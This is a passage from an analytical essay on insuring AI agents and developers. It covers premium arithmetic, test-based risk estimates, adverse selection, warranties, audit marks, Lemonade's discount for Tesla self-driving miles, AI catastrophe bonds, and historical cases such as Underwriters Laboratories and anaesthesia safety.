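*premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system features × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)*

Multiplying the first three terms gives the expected loss. Severity is the average cost of a claim, probability is the chance of a claim each time someone uses the agent, and exposure is the number of uses. If the agent handles one million conversations a year, two in every million lead to a claim, and the average claim costs $100,000, the insurer should expect to pay $200,000 a year.

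The next three terms adjust that figure up or down. System features include safeguards that probably reduce risk, though nobody can say exactly by how much. Sector matters because an agent in financial services can cause market losses and attract regulators, while the same software managing a shop's stock usually can't. The accumulation loading is an extra charge for the chance that one fault causes losses under many policies at once. If the multipliers are 0.8 for good safeguards, 1.5 for banking and 1.2 for accumulation, the expected loss rises by 44%, to $288,000.

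The formula's denominator includes only profit, but an insurer must also pay for staff, commissions, inspections and capital. If profit and these expenses take 35% of the premium, the other 65% must cover the expected claims. With the three adjustments set to 1, the premium is $200,000 divided by 0.65, or about $308,000.

Part of a premium has nothing to do with the customer. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) simulates a market in which companies buy cover for their AI systems. Its pricing rule raises premiums when insurers have recently paid many claims, when panic spreads, or when an insurer is short of capital. These are assumptions of the model, but real insurers also raise premiums after bad years. A vendor could install a good filter and still pay more at renewal because other vendors had accidents.

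### Tests in place of claims records

Severity is the easiest term to estimate without a history of AI claims. A leak of customer records may cost about as much whether a chatbot or a clerk causes it, so the insurer can use figures from past leaks by clerks. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on pricing the risks of AI agents, similarly builds loss scenarios and checks the size of the losses against outside records such as cyber claims, but it doesn't use those records to estimate how often agents fail. Red teaming can add an estimate of the worst case.

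The probability of a loss is hard to estimate for AI agents. A car insurer can look up how often similar drivers crash, but nobody has comparable data for agents. Trout and colleagues propose using the failure rate from performance evaluations instead, much as an actuary would use past claims.

Not every failure leads to a claim, though. Suppose tests find one serious error in 5,000 conversations, or 200 in a million. If one error in 100 leads to a claim, the insurer should expect two claims a year, as in the example above. If one in 20 does, it should expect ten, and the premium rises to $1.5 million. If only one in 500 does, the premium falls to about $62,000.

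If the tests are a fair guide to real errors, a vendor with half the error rate should pay half the premium, whichever of these estimates is right. But that discount saves $31,000 under the lowest estimate and $769,000 under the highest, so a vendor may not know whether a safeguard is worth buying until it gets a quote.

An insurer would learn little by waiting for the vendor's own claims record, because a year without claims is weak evidence of care. A vendor that should expect two claims a year will have none in about 14% of years, and one that should expect a single claim will have none in about 37%. According to Trout and colleagues, agents built on the same model can fail at very different rates, so an insurer that set premiums from an industry-wide claims table would charge them all for the average.

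Insurers often estimate exposure from a company's revenue, although it should be easy to measure. Of two firms that each earn $10 million, one might run 50,000 conversations a year and the other five million. If the insurer charges them the same, the firm with fewer conversations helps pay for the other's accidents. Trout and colleagues want model suppliers to report usage too, much as some cars report mileage to motor insurers.

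### When a safeguard pays for itself

Suppose the vendor could add a second filter that costs $120,000 a year and halves its expected claims. If the premium falls in proportion to expected claims, it drops from $308,000 to $154,000. After paying for the filter, the vendor saves about $34,000 a year.

If the insurer can't see the filter, the premium stays at $308,000 and the vendor recovers none of the $120,000 it spent on the filter. If the insurer can see the filter but caps the discount at 25%, the vendor saves about $77,000, which still doesn't cover the cost.

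An insurer can have good reasons to offer a smaller discount than a customer's test results alone would support. Actuaries usually blend a customer's own results with the average for similar customers, and give the customer's results more weight as the evidence improves. If the average vendor has two claims per million conversations and this vendor's tests suggest one, an insurer that weights the two figures equally will assume 1.5 and offer a 25% discount.

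*AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System* (Ge and Zhu, 2023) gives another reason. It models a company whose AI diagnoses patients from medical samples, and splits the expected loss into errors that the company can reduce, for example by collecting more training data, and an allowance for the AI's unpredictability, which the company can't change. If that allowance made up half the premium, halving the errors would again earn only a 25% discount. Ge and Zhu expect the unpredictability to shrink as people learn more about AI, and they want premiums to change with it, so the same safeguard could earn a larger discount in a few years.

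The full saving of $154,000 is also somewhat overstated. The filter prevents $100,000 of claims. The other $54,000 comes from assuming that the insurer's expenses and profit also fall by half, but inspecting an agent with two filters doesn't cost half as much as inspecting an agent with one. If expenses and profit stay at $108,000, the premium falls by only $100,000 and the filter doesn't save money overall.

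That is the right answer if only insured losses count, because the filter costs more than the claims it prevents. The filter might still be worth having for callers who lose money and never sue, but the premium doesn't reflect their losses.

The saving also depends on the vendor's size. The filter may cost about the same however many people call, while the saving grows with use. A vendor with 100,000 conversations a year would save about $15,000, and it would need roughly 780,000 conversations a year to break even at the full discount. Premiums therefore give the busiest vendors the strongest incentive to use the filter. This makes sense for a safeguard with a fixed cost, because a busy vendor can prevent more harm with the same filter.

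The formula also makes it easy to count a safeguard twice. If the filter halves the error rate in tests and then earns another 25% off as a system feature, the premium falls by 62.5% although claims fall by only 50%. An insurer could avoid this by giving the feature discount only for benefits that tests can't show.

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads. Trout and colleagues contrast filters that try to recognise these attacks with CaMeL, a design that separates the agent's instructions from the data it handles. Both might stop every attack in a test, but an inventive attacker may eventually get past a filter, while CaMeL rules out some attacks by design. An agent that uses CaMeL therefore deserves a lower premium than its test scores alone would give it.

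### How a policy limit shrinks the reward

A policy limit also weakens the link between safety and price, and the effect is greatest for the worst accidents. If a developer has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $50 billion loss, the expected cost to society is $5 million a year. But if the developer's policy has a $50 million limit, its insurer expects to pay only $5,000 a year.

Research that halved the probability would be worth $2.5 million a year to society and $2,500 to the insurer. Because 35% of the premium goes to expenses and profit, the developer's premium would fall by about $3,800. The voice-agent vendor could save 40 times as much by halving its routine claims.

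A premium could even reward a change that makes the world less safe. Suppose the developer also has $200,000 a year in routine claims, and a new version of its model halves them but doubles the chance of the disaster. The drop in routine claims lowers its premium by $154,000, and the added disaster risk raises it by about $7,700. The expected cost of the disaster rises by $5 million a year. The insurer could refuse to cover the new version, but it would lose a profitable customer to avoid an extra $5,000 in expected claims.

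A higher limit gives the insurer more reason to reward safety, but even at $500 million, halving the probability is worth only $25,000 to the insurer, or 1% of its value to society. Trout points out that higher limits also increase moral hazard.

The developer pays for losses above the limit itself. If it had $10 billion left to lose, halving a one in 10,000 annual chance of losing it would be worth $500,000 a year, far more than the saving on its premium. But this incentive works only if managers take such a small chance seriously, and Trout lists optimism and overconfidence among the reasons firms may take too little care.

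### Letting vendors choose their own cover

An insurer can learn something about risks it can't inspect by offering several policies and seeing which one each firm picks. The economists Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz worked out the theory in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (1976). They assumed that customers know whether their own risk is high or low, that insurers don't, and that each customer buys only one policy. An insurer sets both a policy's price and how much of the loss it covers.

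Suppose half of all vendors are careful and have a 1% chance each year of a $1 million loss, while the other half are careless and have a 4% chance. Leaving out the insurer's expenses, full cover should cost a careful vendor $10,000 and a careless one $40,000. An insurer that can't tell them apart might charge everyone $25,000.

A rival can break up this arrangement by offering $400,000 of cover for $6,000. Careful vendors switch, because they were paying two and a half times their expected loss. Careless vendors stay, because they are much more likely to need the full million. The rival expects to pay $4,000 in claims per policy, so it makes a profit. The first insurer is left with customers who each pay $25,000 and cost it $40,000 on average.

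Rothschild and Stiglitz proved that no single policy for everyone can survive this kind of competition. If the market settles down at all, it settles on two policies. Careless vendors buy full cover for $40,000. Careful vendors buy a smaller policy at their own fair rate, just small enough that careless ones don't want it. In this example that is about $245,000 of cover for $2,450. (The figures assume that each vendor has $2 million in assets and a standard, logarithmic dislike of risk.)

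This arrangement can reward safety that no insurer has inspected. A careless vendor that becomes careful can switch to the smaller policy. Its premium and expected uninsured losses then total $10,000 a year instead of $40,000.

But this leaves careful vendors to bear three quarters of a $1 million loss themselves, when they would happily insure all of it at a fair rate. That gives them a reason to pay for an inspection, since a vendor that could prove it was careful could buy full cover for $10,000.

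The market might also never settle. If only one vendor in 20 were careless, a shared policy would cost little more than the careful vendors' fair rate, and both groups would prefer it to the two separate policies. But a rival could then lure away the careful vendors with a policy that covered less, as before.

Several things could stop this sorting from working for AI. Vendors often don't know their own risk. A careless vendor might buy four small policies from four insurers, unless the insurers share information or forbid it. If a bank required every vendor to carry $1 million of cover, careful vendors couldn't choose the smaller policy. A start-up with too few assets to pay a court judgment might pick the small policy even if it was careless.

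The amount of cover can also encourage hidden safety work among vendors that start out alike. In Ge and Zhu's model, the insurer can't see how much effort a vendor puts into its AI, so it sets the premium and the share of each loss it will pay based on how the vendor is likely to respond. Suppose a safeguard the insurer can't see costs $30,000 a year and prevents $100,000 of losses. The vendor will install the safeguard only if it has to bear at least 30% of each loss.

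### Discounts in other kinds of insurance

Nuclear and cyber insurers have given large discounts for safety. Trout and colleagues cite nuclear policies whose prices differed by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports. They also report that cyber insurers often take up to 25% off for good security, such as a second proof of identity at login, software that detects intruders on company computers, and reliable backups.

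A 40% discount on the voice-agent vendor's $308,000 premium would save about $123,000, barely more than the $120,000 cost of the filter. The usual maximum discount for cyber insurance would leave the vendor $43,000 short. Both figures assume the largest discount, and a firm probably has to do several things well to earn that. If the filter were one of four safeguards that together earned 40%, its share might be 10% of the premium, or about $31,000.

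Discounts of this size work best for cheap safeguards. A 10% discount on the premium would cover a logging system that costs $20,000 a year. The insurer may have to make more expensive safeguards a condition of cover.

Fire insurance uses a more finely graded system. The Insurance Services Office, which also wrote the AI exclusions, scores American communities from 0 to 105.5 on how well they can fight fires, based on their emergency communications, fire departments and water supply. Property insurers charge less in places that score well. Trout and colleagues suggest a similar score for AI agents, based on how up to date the safeguards are, how well the vendor monitors the agent, how the agent does in stress tests and how the company manages risk. A score could lower the vendor's premium with each improvement, unlike a pass-or-fail certificate.

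However, a homeowner can't do much about the local fire department, and part of an AI agent's score would similarly depend on a model the vendor rents. The vendor could switch to a safer model more easily than a family could move to a safer town, but only if the score showed which models were safer.

### Half-price miles in Teslas

One American insurer has cut its prices because of an AI system's reported safety record. In January 2026 Lemonade announced that it would charge Tesla owners about half its usual rate for miles driven with Full Self-Driving (FSD), software that drives the car while a person supervises. The cover was due to start in Arizona and Oregon (Reuters report in Carrier Management, 2026). Lemonade extended it to Colorado by June (Recamara, 2026) and to Teslas with older hardware in October (Lemonade, 2026).

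The scheme solves one of the voice-agent vendor's problems, because the insurer can see the safeguard at work. With the owner's permission, the car reports which miles FSD drove and which the owner drove, so nobody has to fill in a questionnaire. Claims Journal (2026) adds that Lemonade's models also account for the car's software version, which matters because the maker can change the software overnight. But the approach works only if the insurer "can see inside the vehicle" (Insurance Business, *Your Tesla is a safer driver than you are says insurer*).

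The evidence behind the discount is weaker. Lemonade justifies it with Tesla's own data, which show 52% fewer crashes with FSD overall, 63% fewer off highways and 14% fewer on highways. Every FSD mile gets the same 50% discount, so an owner who uses FSD only on highways pays half price for miles that, by that data, have only 14% fewer crashes.

Reuters couldn't establish what data Lemonade had, and noted that the US car safety regulator had investigated several crashes involving FSD. Owners may switch the software off in bad weather or heavy traffic, which would make human driving look worse by comparison. NAMIC, an association of insurers, argues that before insurers price automated miles differently, they need credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of crashes, and on repair costs (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*).

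Tesla's own insurance business appears to offer a much smaller discount. It takes up to 10% off the monthly premium of owners who use FSD for more than half their miles, and Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for Insurance* says the discount grows with the share of miles driven on FSD. Tesla presumably knows more about FSD than Lemonade does, which seems to suggest that Lemonade's 50% discount is far too large.

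The two offers may be closer than they look, because Lemonade's pay-per-mile bill has a fixed part as well as a charge for each mile, as NerdWallet's *Lemonade Auto Insurance Review 2026* (2026) explains. If an owner pays $60 a month plus six cents a mile and drives 1,000 miles in a month, half of them with FSD, halving the charge for the FSD miles cuts the bill from $120 to $105, a saving of 12.5%.

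Lemonade should be able to find out fairly soon whether its price is right, because car crashes are common. Of 100 crashes over equal distances with and without FSD, about 33 should happen with FSD if the software is twice as safe, and about 50 if it makes no difference. There seem to be no public figures yet on what the FSD miles have cost in claims. An insurer of AI agents that gets two or three claims a year would have to wait far longer for a comparable check.

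The discount goes to the car's owner rather than to Tesla, which writes the software and benefits only if cheaper insurance helps it sell cars. That seems plausible, since Recamara cites an average of $4,149 a year to insure a Tesla, compared with $2,513 for all vehicles. Lemonade's co-founder Shai Wininger has also said the company will cut its rates further as updates make FSD safer. For AI agents, an insurer could charge a vendor less for using a safer model. The model's developer would gain if vendors compared insurance costs when choosing a model.

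### Prices set to win customers

A low premium can mean that an insurer thinks the risk is low or that it wants more customers, and a customer can't tell which from the price alone. Lemonade lost about $43.7 million in the third quarter of 2026, up from $37.5 million a year earlier (Hemenway, 2026, *Insurtech Lemonade Posts $43.7M Loss for Q3*). This shows that an insurer can keep selling policies while it loses money, though Lemonade also sells home, renters and pet insurance, so the loss may not come from charging too little for Tesla miles.

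Trout acknowledges that critics of the idea of insurers as regulators have found cases of insurers underpricing risk to gain market share. Underpricing is tempting in liability insurance because insurers collect premiums now and may not have to pay claims until years later. A new insurer can report rapid growth long before anyone knows whether its prices were high enough. The temptation may be stronger for a managing general agent that earns commission on each sale.

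Insurers can also underprice by accident. Suppose five insurers quote for the voice-agent vendor, whose true expected claims are $200,000. Their estimates are right on average but typically off by about $60,000 in either direction. The vendor takes the cheapest quote, which usually comes from the insurer that has underestimated the risk most. On average the lowest of five such estimates is about $130,000, which gives a premium of about $200,000. That covers the expected claims but leaves nothing for expenses or profit. The less insurers know about a risk, the more their estimates will differ, so accidental underpricing is a particular danger for AI.

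Underpricing makes safety work less worthwhile. If the underpriced premium is $200,000, halving it saves the vendor $100,000, so the $120,000 filter now costs more than it saves, even when the insurer can see it and gives the full discount. An insurer with no margin will also be tempted to skip the red team.

Trout and colleagues hope that shared standards will limit this race to the bottom by setting a minimum that every vendor must meet to get cover. That would help if reinsurers required insurers to enforce the minimum. Otherwise, an insurer short of customers could waive it as well as lower its price.

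Insurers usually stop underpricing once the claims come in. Cyber insurers raised their premiums after ransomware attacks surged in 2020 and 2021. If AI insurers had to do the same and the vendor's premium rose from $200,000 to $400,000, the filter could save the vendor $200,000 a year and would easily pay for itself. The vendor's incentive to install the filter would then be strongest just after the accidents that drove up the price.

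## What outsiders can learn from a firm's insurance

If the voice-agent vendor installs its second filter and its premium halves, the bank probably won't find out, because insurers and their clients usually keep premiums confidential. A careless rival that pays far more for the same cover can show the bank identical proof of insurance.

The bank has to judge the vendor by what it can see, which may be a certificate of insurance, a policy limit, a warranty, an audit mark or something the vendor has told its investors.

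### Certificates, limits and premiums

A certificate of insurance is a short summary that a vendor's broker sends to a customer. It usually names the insurer and lists the types of policy, their dates and their limits. It normally leaves out the premium and most of the exclusions. The customer could therefore receive a certificate for $5 million of professional liability cover and never learn that an endorsement excludes AI. The vendor could also cancel the policy a month later.

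The range of AI insurance that insurers advertise seems a poor guide to which AI failures are common. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They used public material because signed contracts are generally private, and they warn that the two can differ. They also describe a follow-up study that matched the threats to 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents. Seven products covered model drift, in which a system gets worse as the world changes, but none of the incidents involved it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. The count may understate drift, which rarely makes the news.

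A high limit is ambiguous too. An insurer that offers a vendor $50 million of cover may have inspected the vendor's agent and judged it safe. Or the vendor may have a large budget, a customer whose contract requires that much cover, or even an expectation of trouble. Boyer (2012), in *Insurer Information, Insiders and Initial Public Offering*, cites a study of 72 American companies that had just gone public. Those with more directors' and officers' insurance were more likely to face lawsuits over the price of their shares.

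A customer who saw only the premium could mistake a safer vendor for a riskier one. Suppose a careful vendor handles five million calls a year with one claim per million, while a careless one handles 100,000 calls with ten claims per million. If each claim costs $100,000 and 65% of the premium goes to claims, the careful vendor pays about $769,000 and the careless one about $154,000. The careful vendor pays five times as much, although its agent is ten times safer per call. The customer would also need to know the number of calls to see that the careful vendor pays 15 cents a call and the careless one $1.54.

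### What directors' insurance tells investors

Legal scholars and economists have studied whether outsiders can learn about a firm from its premiums mainly in directors' and officers' insurance. Griffith (2005), in *Uncovering a Gatekeeper*, argued that if the market worked well, better-run companies would pay less for this cover, so investors could learn something useful from the premiums. But companies had no incentive to publish the figures, and US securities regulators didn't make them. Griffith wanted the regulators to make companies disclose their premiums, limits, deductibles and the insurer's name.

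Canadian companies typically do disclose their premiums and limits, so Boyer could test the idea on companies that went public there from 1996. Before setting a price, an insurer reads the company's application, studies its accounts and interviews its senior managers. Boyer found that companies that paid more per dollar of cover had lower and more volatile share returns in their first year on the market. Boyer and Stern (2014) report the same pattern in *D&O insurance and IPO performance*.

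This is good evidence that an insurer's price can reflect information that the public lacks. The link to returns disappeared after the first year, which Boyer takes to mean that investors had by then learned what the insurers knew. But investors first saw the premium in documents published after the company's first annual report, when much of that year had passed. An AI vendor that updates its agent every two weeks would have changed it many times before a yearly disclosure appeared.

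Insurers of directors also have long experience of shareholder lawsuits, while AI insurers have seen few claims. Boyer's measure wouldn't suit the bank. If the careful vendor above had a limit of $10 million and the careless one $2 million, both would pay about 7.7 cents per dollar of cover. That rate may help a shareholder judge how likely the company is to make a claim, but the bank wants to know the risk per call. The industry-wide figures that Trout and colleagues want insurers to report wouldn't help the bank compare two vendors either.

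### When a warranty identifies a careful vendor

A vendor can show its warranty to anyone. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) considered a buyer who can't judge a product in advance but can tell afterwards whether it failed. Let *b₁* be the product's value to the buyer if it works and *b₂* its value if it fails. If the product fails, a full warranty pays the difference, *w = b₁ − b₂*. A seller that charges *p* for a product that works with probability *π* keeps *p − (1 − π)w* on average.

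Suppose the agent is worth $500,000 to the bank if it works and $200,000 if it fails, so a full warranty pays $300,000 if it fails. The bank will pay up to $400,000 for the agent with that warranty. At that price, a careful vendor whose agent fails 1% of the time keeps $397,000 on average after warranty payouts, and a careless one whose agent fails 10% of the time keeps $370,000.

Now a vendor offers its agent for $390,000 with no warranty. A careful vendor would earn $7,000 less this way than by selling with the warranty, so the bank can infer that this vendor is careless. The bank would pay at most $370,000 for a careless vendor's agent without a warranty, so it turns the offer down.

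Grossman proved that under these conditions every seller offers a full warranty. A missing or partial warranty is therefore a warning, but a full one doesn't show that the seller is careful. With a full warranty, the bank is equally well off whether the agent works or fails, so it doesn't need to know whether the vendor is careful. The careful vendor still earns $27,000 more, so the warranty rewards safety without revealing it. Grossman contrasts this with a model by the economist Michael Spence, in which better firms offer larger warranties and buyers can rank firms by them. That requires buyers to know how warranty size relates to quality, which nobody yet knows for AI agents.

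Grossman's result also assumes that the seller knows its product's quality, that both sides can easily verify a failure, and that the buyer can't affect how likely a failure is. An AI vendor may not know its agent's weaknesses. The bank might cause a failure by giving the agent an outdated list of fees, and a caller may never notice a wrong answer. Some AI warranties refund only the licence fee, which is far less than a full warranty would pay.

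A start-up with $2 million may need insurance to make its warranty believable, but the insurance can also make the warranty a weaker signal of quality. Grossman notes that cover from an outside insurer does the same job as a seller's own warranty only if the insurer knows each seller's quality and charges accordingly, which seemed rare. Suppose an insurer backs both vendors' warranties at the average expected cost of $16,500. Each vendor then keeps $383,500, so the careful one earns nothing extra. Both would prefer to sell without a warranty for $390,000, so the bank could no longer tell which vendor had made an offer without a warranty.

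Buyers also have to claim on a warranty for it to penalise errors. Golding (1982), in *Warranties as Signals of Product Quality*, studied markets where some buyers never claim. If a vendor promises $200 for every misquoted fee but customers claim for only half of them, an error costs the vendor $100 on average, and the warranty gives it no reason to spend more than that to prevent one. Golding also found that sellers have no incentive to minimise the hassle of claiming. A vendor that demanded a recording and a signed form for each error could offer a generous warranty quite cheaply, because fewer customers would claim.

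Buyers seem to value warranties. Che, Katayama and colleagues (2019) found in *Warranty, Seller Reputation, and Buyer Experience* that used cars sold for more on eBay when they came with a warranty. But the buyers may have been paying for the protection, so the higher prices don't show that the cars with warranties were better.

### Insurers' marks and credit ratings

Customers who will never read an insurance policy can still see an audit mark such as AIUC-1. Credit ratings do a similar job for bonds. Both have the problem that the firm being assessed pays for the assessment and can shop around for a lenient assessor.

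In the earlier example of firms buying back their AI cover, half of the firms were careful, and only one careless firm in five could pass the inspection. Five in six of the firms that passed were therefore careful. But if a careless vendor can apply to five inspectors who judge independently, it has a 67% chance of passing at least one, and only 60% of the vendors with a mark are careful. Inspectors could publish their refusals so that customers can allow for this, or they could agree on a common test.

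A weak mark can do harm if customers trust it too much. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many investors bought top-rated mortgage securities and did little checking of their own. Suppose the bank's own tests would catch half of the careless vendors. With those tests alone, it would have about a 67% chance of choosing a careful vendor. If it relied instead on the mark that vendors can shop for, its chance would fall to 60%.

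Defenders of insurance reply that an insurer pays for its mistakes, whereas a rating agency that gave a bad bond a top grade didn't repay the investors. Boyer sees this as a good reason for insurers to measure risk properly. Moreira Tomei and colleagues also expect insurance to make "safety-washing", or exaggerating how safe a product is, less appealing.

That is a good reason to trust an insurer's price, but the bank sees only that an insurer agreed to cover the vendor. Boyer sums up the underwriter's view as "there are no bad risks, just badly priced risks". An insurer may be willing to cover a careless vendor for $1.5 million a year, and the vendor's certificate won't show the price. In their opinion piece, Trout and colleagues accept that insurers who can't model the risk can't help firms signal quality. An insurer that could model it might award a mark only to vendors whose premium per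 call was below a published level. Customers would then learn something about the price without seeing the contract.

### How a catastrophe bond works

Investors in a catastrophe bond also lose money when they misjudge a risk, and outsiders can see what they charge for taking it. Suppose an insurer is worried about a hurricane in Florida. Investors put money into a separate company, which keeps it in safe assets, and the insurer pays them a yearly sum called a coupon. If a hurricane meets a condition in the contract, called the trigger, some or all of the money goes to the insurer. Otherwise the investors get it back when the bond ends.

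An insurer can agree a premium privately with one client, but the seller of a bond has to show its terms to many possible buyers. The trade publication Artemis collects these bonds' expected losses and their spreads, meaning the extra return investors receive for taking the risk. Investors can also resell a bond, so its price may move as soon as there is news, while a premium usually stays fixed until renewal.

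AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that frontier developers use such bonds to cover extreme accidents. The author, Daniel Reti, co-founded a start-up that works on measuring AI risk, according to AI Frontiers. Reti assumes that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year. They would want a yearly coupon of 10% to 14% of their investment, enough to cover that 2% plus four to six times as much for taking on a poorly understood risk. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, together they could get $350 million to $500 million of cover.

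Each developer's coupon would include a surcharge based on an independent index of its safety practices, so safer developers would pay less. Reti also thinks the bonds would inform the public, because if investors refused to buy them at plausible prices, that could be a sign that the risk of a catastrophe is higher than developers or regulators had assumed.

### What the price would reveal

The price would be hard to turn into a probability, because it includes a charge for uncertainty. According to Reti, investors in past catastrophe bonds have typically wanted the expected loss plus an extra two to five times that amount. If a bond pays 12% a year, investors could be expecting to lose 4% and wanting an extra 8%, or expecting to lose 2% and wanting an extra 10%. They may also charge more because an AI disaster would probably lower the price of technology shares at the same time. If nobody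 buys a bond, investors may see great danger, or they may just be unable to judge the risk.

Comparing prices would be more useful. If two developers sold bonds with the same trigger and one had to pay 12% and the other 18%, investors would probably be more worried about the second. But if all five developers shared one pool of money, as Reti's estimate of the market's size suggests, investors would set one price for the whole group. Any difference between the developers' coupons would come from the safety index, so customers could learn as much by reading the index.

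Reti accepts that investors can't price a danger they don't know about, and says that developers would have to publish measures of their risks and submit to outside audits. One objection, in a second AI Frontiers article, is that bond markets, like insurers, will probably need historical data that hardly exists for AI. A market could still combine what many investors know and pay them to look for more, but the price of a developer's bond wouldn't reflect a worrying test result that the developer hid from everyone.

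Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026) propose similar bonds in *AI Risk Bonds* for the unpredictable failures of today's AI systems. In their model, the return that investors demand depends on what they believe about a system, and usually falls when the developer discloses more. This rewards openness, but the price would still reflect investors' beliefs, which could be wrong.

The proposal lets each developer choose the trigger for its own bond, and predicts that investors will demand a higher return if the trigger is too narrow. That seems backwards, because investors lose money only when the trigger is met. A narrow trigger protects them, so they should accept a lower return. A developer could then get a cheap bond by covering only events that will almost never happen, and outsiders might mistake the low cost for a sign of safety.

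Choosing one trigger for everyone is also difficult. Reti suggests three kinds. Court-awarded damages would track the harm fairly well, but investors and victims might wait years for a ruling. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without permission, would allow fast payment, but the event might not match the harm. Total losses across the industry would avoid disputes over which developer was to blame, but careful developers would share the cost of accidents caused by careless ones.

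Leung and colleagues attribute the absence of AI catastrophe bonds to the lack of an accepted trigger, since possible triggers such as an outage or the withdrawal of a faulty model may not match insured losses. Moreira Tomei and colleagues cite the CrowdStrike incident of 2024, when a faulty security update crashed millions of computers, as a case where triggers didn't match actual losses. An AI bond that paid out only when a model went offline for 24 hours would pay nothing if the model stayed online and gave dangerous advice for a month. Outsiders could learn from the bond's price about the chance of long outages, but very little about the risk of dangerous advice.

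The size of the bond caps investors' losses, just as a policy limit caps an insurer's, so outsiders could not tell from its price how far the damage might exceed $500 million.

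## Whether insurance has reduced harm in other industries

Insurers have tried to make their clients safer for more than a century, and scholars disagree about how often they succeeded.

*Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), by the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, argues that governments could hand some regulation over to insurers. A regulator has to find out what firms do, set a standard and decide how heavily to reward or punish them. They say government regulators have no special advantage in getting the information this takes, and their pay doesn't depend on results. Insurers already collect data on accidents, and they lose money if their standards are too lax.

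Insurers have tools besides the premium for reducing harm. Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance* lists seven activities of liability insurers that resemble regulation: setting prices, choosing clients, writing contract terms, managing claims, advising clients on preventing losses, paying for research and dealing with public regulators.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that it is misleading to suggest insurance can replace or greatly strengthen safety regulation. In their view, insurers would have to do much more than offset the moral hazard that insurance creates.

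The evidence from other industries is mixed. Trout cites a study that found strong evidence of moral hazard among insured American drivers, and another in which insurers coached employers mainly on how to avoid discrimination lawsuits. By contrast, a study of American drivers found that those who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became about 30% safer. Safer drivers were also more likely to sign up, so simply comparing monitored and unmonitored drivers would have overstated the effect of monitoring.

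### Trout's test

Trout tries to settle the dispute by asking what stops uninsured firms from taking enough care, and whether insurers can reduce that problem by more than moral hazard worsens it.

Suppose a company ought to spend $100,000 a year on safety but spends only $60,000, because it couldn't pay for a disaster anyway. After it buys insurance, it becomes less careful and cuts this to $40,000. If the insurer's conditions then add $45,000, the company spends $85,000, which is more than before, and insurance has had a net regulatory effect. If they add only $10,000, the company spends $50,000 and the public is worse off than it was without insurance. If the company had already been spending $100,000, insurers would have had nothing to improve.

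A very large firm may also take too little care because it expects the government to rescue it. Trout expects insurers to help most with rare, large accidents that hurt people other than the firm's customers. Customers can punish a firm for frequent small failures by leaving, but people who live downstream of a chemical plant can't punish it that way.

Research on pollution insurance broadly fits this pattern. According to Trout, insurance against frequent, minor pollution has sometimes made things worse or helped only a little, while insurance against large accidents such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced harm. People in the industry also told Trout that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies with limits above about $100 million, which is twice the $50 million limit that AIUC advertises for AI agents.

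The test is hard to apply because nobody can observe what a firm would have spent without insurance. Conclusions from each historical case therefore depend partly on a guess about what would have happened if insurers had not been involved.

### Wiring and the UL mark

Electricity brought new fire hazards into buildings, and in 1894 property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) to study them. UL wrote standards, tested products and put its mark on those that passed. Insurers came to require the mark for cover, and shops came to expect it on the appliances they stocked. Customers who knew nothing about insulation could look for the mark, and manufacturers whose lamps were too dangerous to earn it risked losing sales.

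No law required the mark at first, but governments later adopted codes that referred to it. The American electrical code, for example, requires some equipment to have a certificate from an approved body such as UL. The National Fire Protection Association, another nonprofit that insurers founded, drafted that code.

Trout and colleagues give a modern example, the arc-fault circuit interrupter, which cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking. UL introduced a standard for the device in 1996, and the electrical code required it three years later. Government engineers estimated that it could prevent at least half of electrical fires. Home fires involving electrical failure fell 27%, from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, even though the number of homes grew.

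The national totals don't separate homes with the device from homes without it, and wiring and appliances changed in other ways over those 23 years. Insurers no longer fund UL, so the device is better evidence for independent standards with legal backing than for insurance. The insurers' clearest contribution came earlier, when they paid for a testing laboratory that governments hadn't asked for and gave manufacturers a reason to use it.

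### Why fewer patients died under anaesthesia

A hospital can learn little from very rare deaths. If anaesthesia kills one patient in 10,000, a hospital that treats 20,000 patients a year will see about two deaths, perhaps with unrelated causes. Malpractice insurers see claims from hundreds of hospitals.

After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists set up the Closed Claims Project, which began work in the mid-1980s. Insurers opened their confidential files on finished claims to anaesthetists, who read them to find recurring mistakes. The project turned the findings into recommended practices, and anaesthetists who adopted these paid lower premiums.

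Trout and colleagues report that deaths from anaesthesia fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, and that experts widely regard the project as a major cause of the decline. Over the same period, the share of claims that involved death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%. Anaesthetists' premiums also fell substantially, although the average payment per successful claim rose.

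The change in the mix of claims is weak evidence that harm fell. If 56 of every 100 claims involved death or brain damage, and patients then brought 75 more claims over minor injuries, the share involving death or brain damage would fall to 32% even though just as many patients had died or suffered brain damage.

The tenfold fall in deaths is more impressive, but the project can't have caused any improvement before the mid-1980s. Hospitals were also buying new monitoring equipment in the 1980s. Pulse oximeters measure the oxygen in a patient's blood with a finger clip, and carbon dioxide monitors can show that a breathing tube is in the wrong place. The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted monitoring standards in 1986, when the project had barely started. Training and drugs also improved.

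So the project probably deserves some of the credit for the tenfold fall, but the evidence doesn't justify giving it all the credit. Separating the causes would require death rates from hospitals that bought the monitors at different times and had different insurers, rather than national averages.

The equipment and the project also complemented each other. The claims files showed that breathing problems lay behind many of the worst injuries, which gave hospitals a reason to buy monitors that could catch them. Insurers could be useful without inventing the solution, by helping doctors see which problem killed the most patients and rewarding those who dealt with it.

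### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

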